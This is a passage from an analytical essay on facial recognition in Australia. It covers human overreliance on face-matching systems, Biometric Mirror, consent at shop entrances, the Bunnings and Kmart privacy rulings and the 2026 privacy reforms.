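Face matching is a better test of overtrust because every pair of photographs has a right answer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants first decided alone whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and decided again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. They would have scored 92.3% by copying the system every time, so they must have rejected many of its correct answers. But on the few pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level, depending on the viewing time, because people switched from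 correct answers to the system's wrong ones. Although participants trusted the system too little on average, that would not help someone it had wrongly matched.

The participants were members of the public, and trained examiners do better at matching faces. But the result is evidence against the idea that people generally overtrust computers, and a reason not to rely on untrained people to catch a computer's mistakes.

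What people are told about a system's accuracy can change how they use it. In the first experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 participants matched faces while receiving advice from a system that was right about 93% of the time. The researchers described it as 95% accurate, as 70% accurate or as having an unknown accuracy. Wrong advice made participants do worse under all three descriptions, especially when they believed the system was 95% accurate. Users of Biometric Mirror could easily have mistaken its confidence values for accuracy rates, although the values measured only the model's certainty in its own answers. Wouters and colleagues did not test whether those numbers made people like P03 more willing to believe the readings.

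## Opacity, consent and the case for legal limits in Australia

In their 2018 article for The Conversation, Wouters and Vetere imagine cases where computers misjudge people. A driver loses their licence because a traffic camera got their speed wrong, a handshake looks like a drug deal on a surveillance camera, and an algorithm wrongly rules an applicant ineligible for a university degree. Wouters and Vetere call such systems black boxes because the people affected can't inspect the reasoning, which makes the decisions hard to appeal.

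The driver needs the photograph and proof that the camera was working, and the two people who shook hands need the footage. None of them has to know how the software works, because the evidence can show that the software was wrong. Only the applicant needs the reasoning behind the decision. So access to the evidence would be enough for many appeals, and it is much easier to provide than an explanation of a neural network.

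To make an AI system's reasoning clear, Wouters and Vetere suggest explainable AI, which gives the grounds for its decisions in terms that anyone can follow. Their colleague Tim Miller was researching it. They also want interfaces that disclose the AI's assumptions, and a better-informed public debate, which Biometric Mirror was meant to start. Wouters and colleagues write that the display itself "remained silent on explaining its internal logic", and one interviewee (P20) wanted to know what was behind the analysis.

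Even a perfect explanation would not improve a bad inference. Suppose Biometric Mirror had shown P19, the carer with a low score for responsibility, an explanation that his photograph resembled those of people whom strangers had thought irresponsible. The explanation would have been clear and true, but it would not have justified refusing him a job. It would at least have shown him that the whole method was flawed. But an employer could send every rejected applicant the same explanation and keep using the method unless somebody had the power to stop it. Wouters and Vetere did not ask for a law to give anyone that power.

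### Emergencies, apps and fine print

In 2020 Wouters and Kelly wrote about surveillance that governments had introduced for the pandemic. They asked readers to imagine that a thermal camera wrongly identifies them as feverish when they come back from the weekly shopping. The camera might be broken, or a person or program might misread its output. They wrote that the result in most democracies might be no worse than compulsory quarantine, but that other governments might shame people publicly or limit their movements.

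Wouters and Kelly were more worried that the systems would outlast the emergency. Operators were adding the new tools to existing camera networks, and the two saw a risk of "irreversibly releasing oppressive systems onto society". They don't explain why the systems would stay, or give an example of one that did. Aaina Agarwal, an American human rights lawyer who sat on the December 2021 panel with Wouters (UTS), offered a reason. Even if police needed a warrant and could search only for terrorists or abducted children, she said, the state would still have to build the whole surveillance infrastructure for those exceptions.

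Face recognition has since spread in Australian shops, but in response to theft and violence rather than the pandemic. The hardware chain Bunnings began using it in 2018, before the pandemic. The spread supports the general worry that surveillance expands, but not the prediction that the pandemic would cause it.

The 2020 article proposed education as the remedy. Wouters and Kelly welcomed the Australian government's 2018 commitment to AI programs in schools, wanted pupils to learn how such technologies go wrong, and wondered whether the budget would last. Teaching might reduce the ignorance that the field study found, but it would not help a shopper who understands the camera at the door and has no way to avoid it.

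The TikTok article in Pursuit (2021), which Wouters probably wrote or co-wrote, calls for legal limits on "ubiquitous technological surveillance", as the Australian Human Rights Commission had recommended. It argues that consent in the fine print of a privacy policy "just doesn't cut it", and that automatic tagging could capture people who appear in other users' videos but had never agreed to anything. It notes that TikTok had not applied its faceprint terms to users in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland.

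The article also claims that entertaining apps get people used to surveillance, so that they question it less. It offers no evidence for this, and Australian opinion has moved the other way. The share of people who consider facial recognition one of the biggest privacy risks they face rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026, according to the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (*Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*). The survey doesn't refute the claim, because news about shops scanning faces may have alarmed people whom the apps had reassured. Wouters was open to the same criticism. Two months earlier, he and Rogerson had presented the game Biometric DnD. They explained its biases in their article, but players who never read it may have noticed only the game.

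### A camera at the door of a shopping centre

A shopping centre with a camera at each entrance could use face recognition to check everyone who enters against a watchlist of people banned for violence, and facial analysis to choose advertisements for the screens inside.

Shoppers first need to know about the facial recognition. P11 suggested labels at doors and beside cameras that would explain "what data is captured, how it is processed and why". P14 didn't mind law enforcement getting information but thought the public should be told. A label would have to be outside, where people could read it before they came into the camera's view. It would also have to mention the advertising, because a sign that mentioned only safety would be misleading.

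Refusing is harder because, as P11 pointed out, "the only way to opt-out is to not enter", and Wouters and colleagues add that staying away may be impractical or even impossible. P40 thought Biometric Mirror was ethical because it asked permission, whereas people in public "don't really consent to being surveilled". For advertising, the centre could leave the analysis off and let interested shoppers turn it on. That wouldn't work for the watchlist, because if there were a second entrance without a camera, a banned person would use it.

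Consent is therefore the wrong safeguard for a watchlist. Scanning everyone is acceptable, if at all, only when the danger is serious and the intrusion is small, and the shop shouldn't be the only one to decide whether those conditions are met.

P11 also wanted people to be able to review and amend their data, perhaps with a mobile app. *Privacy Reform*, from the Attorney-General's Department, mentions existing rights to access and correct personal information. But to show a shopper her record, the centre would have to keep it and know it was hers, probably by scanning her face again. If the record is only an estimate of her age, deleting it at once protects her better. P07 likewise thought a reading should not be kept forever, because it was "often just a snapshot". Correction matters much more for the watchlist, because someone may be listed by mistake and not find out until a guard stops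 her.

To appeal, she would have to learn that a match was the reason, see the stored photograph, and reach someone with the authority to remove it. Even a quick appeal would come after the guard had stopped her in front of other shoppers, so it can't make up for careless matching.

Wouters and colleagues attribute these proposals to participants in general, but cite only one participant, P11, for the labels, the app and the impossibility of opting out. The proposals are sensible, but they are weak evidence of what the public wants.

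### What the panel thought the technology was good for

Santow asked each member of the 2021 panel for a good use of facial recognition. Anderson, the police executive, chose identity checks for online services, saying they could protect people from identity crime. Amanda Robinson of the Australian Red Cross described Trace the Face, a program that compares biometric data with refugee databases to reunite families separated by conflict. She said the Red Cross was making sure it could provide the service without biometrics if necessary. People generally want the match to succeed in both cases. Agarwal saw little risk in using facial recognition to unlock a phone, but could think of no good use in society more broadly.

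Wouters also found it hard to name a good use of face recognition. He praised medicine for the safeguard of leaving decisions to professionals, but added that he meant machine learning more broadly.

How well that safeguard works depends on the professional. Anderson cited research in which automatic matching combined with human review was more accurate than either alone. But in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, untrained people who were given a system's advice did worse than the system alone. A shop guard may be more like those participants than like a doctor or a trained police examiner.

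Anderson also explained that consent has a limited role in policing because suspects don't always cooperate, so privacy law in New South Wales applies differently to the police than to other bodies. He listed other laws that do apply, including one against conduct that is unreasonable, unjust or improperly discriminatory, even if otherwise lawful. But he conceded that this framework "wasn't necessarily specifically designed for" facial recognition. His force was not using live face recognition in public places. McConvey (2026) reports in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial* that police in that state began a trial of it in June 2026, with cameras on a marked van, and did not consult the privacy commissioner.

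Wouters thought that "ethicists in their ivory tower" dominated such discussions and that the public should have more say. But the public's answer depends on the question. In a poll for the Australian Retail Council, an industry body, 81% supported using the technology to identify people who had threatened shop staff with a weapon, as Christopher Kelly (2026) reports in *Retailers welcome WA’s facial recognition tech trail*. Some of them could also be among the 45% who see facial recognition as one of their biggest privacy risks. The poll doesn't show how many people would accept having their own faces scanned so that shops could identify those who had made such threats.

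### The rulings on Bunnings and Kmart

Australia's Privacy Act treats biometric information as sensitive. A business must therefore get consent before collecting it or show that an exception applies, as Mondaq's *Can my retail business use facial recognition technology?* explains. The main rulings on shops are about matching faces, not judging character.

Bunnings used face recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that this breached the Act. Bunnings appealed, arguing that it was "unreasonable or impracticable" to get every customer's consent (Biometric Update's *Australia's OAIC rules on Kmart's use of facial recognition*). On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal largely agreed with Bunnings. *Facial recognition technology on trial*, a summary by the law firm Gadens, explains that the company could rely on exceptions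 to the consent rule because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft. The tribunal also considered the stores' size and layout, and that they sell axes and drills, which customers can use as weapons.

Although Bunnings won in part, the tribunal upheld the findings that it had not properly told customers about the scanning and had lacked adequate policies, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*. The tribunal also left in place the finding that the Act covers systems that hold a person's data for only milliseconds. On the day of the ruling, OAIC added that Bunnings should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. Kind did not appeal.

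So the law already requires something like the labels P11 wanted, and the tribunal has confirmed that a large retailer broke the rule, but the law does not give shoppers a right to refuse.

Kmart scanned the faces of everyone who entered 28 of its stores between June 2020 and July 2022 to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. In August 2025 Kind ruled this unlawful, and the tribunal will hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027. Refund fraud is less serious than assault, so the tribunal's decision should help show how serious a problem must be to justify scanning everyone. Kind said the two decisions "do not impose a ban" (The Lawyer Mag's *Privacy commissioner faults Kmart's facial recognition technology use to fight refund fraud*).

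Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much the Bunnings ruling permits. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* stresses that the tribunal kept Kind's demanding test and that the result depended on Bunnings' particular circumstances. Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, fears widespread scanning in shops and other private spaces. Later events give that fear some support. The supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths have trialled facial recognition, according to Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026). In December 2026, Bunnings announced that it would introduce scanning in South Australia from February 2027, in Victoria from mid-year and then elsewhere, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026). Bunnings says it will delete, within two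 seconds, the data of anyone who doesn't match. The regulator says it did not endorse the plan.

Strict limits could make it harder to protect shops and their staff. Bunnings recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive, intimidating or violent events in 2025–26. The Australian Retail Council says that 10% of offenders commit about 60% of retail crime, so a watchlist could help. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, told Information Age that cameras help to investigate crime, not prevent it, and that Bunnings already has them. But an ordinary camera can't warn staff that someone who attacked them last month has just walked in.

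None of these figures shows that scanning reduces violence. Kmart told SBS's *Unlawful* that threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85% between August 2024 and March 2025, but it had stopped scanning in July 2022, so the rise is poor evidence that stopping caused it. Bunnings could provide better evidence by publishing its incidents by state, because its staggered rollout means that for a few months it would be scanning customers in South Australia but not in Victoria.

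### The new disclosure duty and the draft privacy bill

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies (OAIC, *ADM Issues Paper*, 2026). The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The decision must also be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*. A score that helps a recruiter reject applicants would probably qualify. An alert that leads a guard to turn a shopper away is less certain to qualify, because exclusion from one shop may not be a significant enough effect.

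This duty partly addresses the 2018 complaint about black boxes. People will be able to find out that an organisation uses such a program, but the duty does not give rejected applicants a right to appeal or to know why they were rejected. The information will appear in the privacy policy, the fine print that the TikTok article described as inadequate.

A draft bill would come closer to what that article advocated. The government published it for comment on 31 August 2026 and promised consent without "hidden terms, or take-it-or-leave-it conditions" (Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026)). Consent would have to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. Organisations could generally handle personal information only in ways that were "fair and reasonable", and describing a practice in a privacy policy would not be enough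 to meet that standard. In its consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department attributes many of the proposals to a long-running review of the Privacy Act, so there is no reason to credit Wouters with them.

The bill would most affect the imaginary shopping centre's advertising. The centre would have to consider whether shoppers expected the analysis, whether they had a genuine choice and whether it could manage with less information. If its software inferred a sensitive fact such as religion, the centre would count as collecting that fact once it recorded or used it, and would generally need consent. A "responsibility" score is not obviously sensitive, so a system like Biometric Mirror might not need consent for it, but using the score would still have to be fair and reasonable.

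The bill would change the watchlist less. It keeps an exception for organisations that suspect unlawful activity or serious wrongdoing and reasonably believe they need the information to act on it. According to the consultation paper, this can cover proactive monitoring before anyone has identified a specific offence. Another exception would let organisations collect sensitive information without consent if it comes from publicly available documents, which can include photographs, videos and social media posts. The collection would still have to be fair and reasonable, but this exception could weaken consent in the setting the TikTok article was about.

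The government also plans to make organisations give a written decision on privacy complaints within 60 days and explain how to seek a review. That would be a step towards the appeals that Wouters and Vetere wanted, although 60 days is a long wait for somebody who has just been turned away from a shop.

At the 2021 panel, Santow said he was leading a project at the University of Technology Sydney to outline a model law for facial recognition, which would prohibit some uses, put strict safeguards on others and encourage safe ones. For shops, Australia still relies on the general Privacy Act, and the 2026 bill would amend that Act instead of replacing it with a special law. Each retailer must therefore judge for itself whether its plan is lawful, and may find out only years later that the regulator disagrees.
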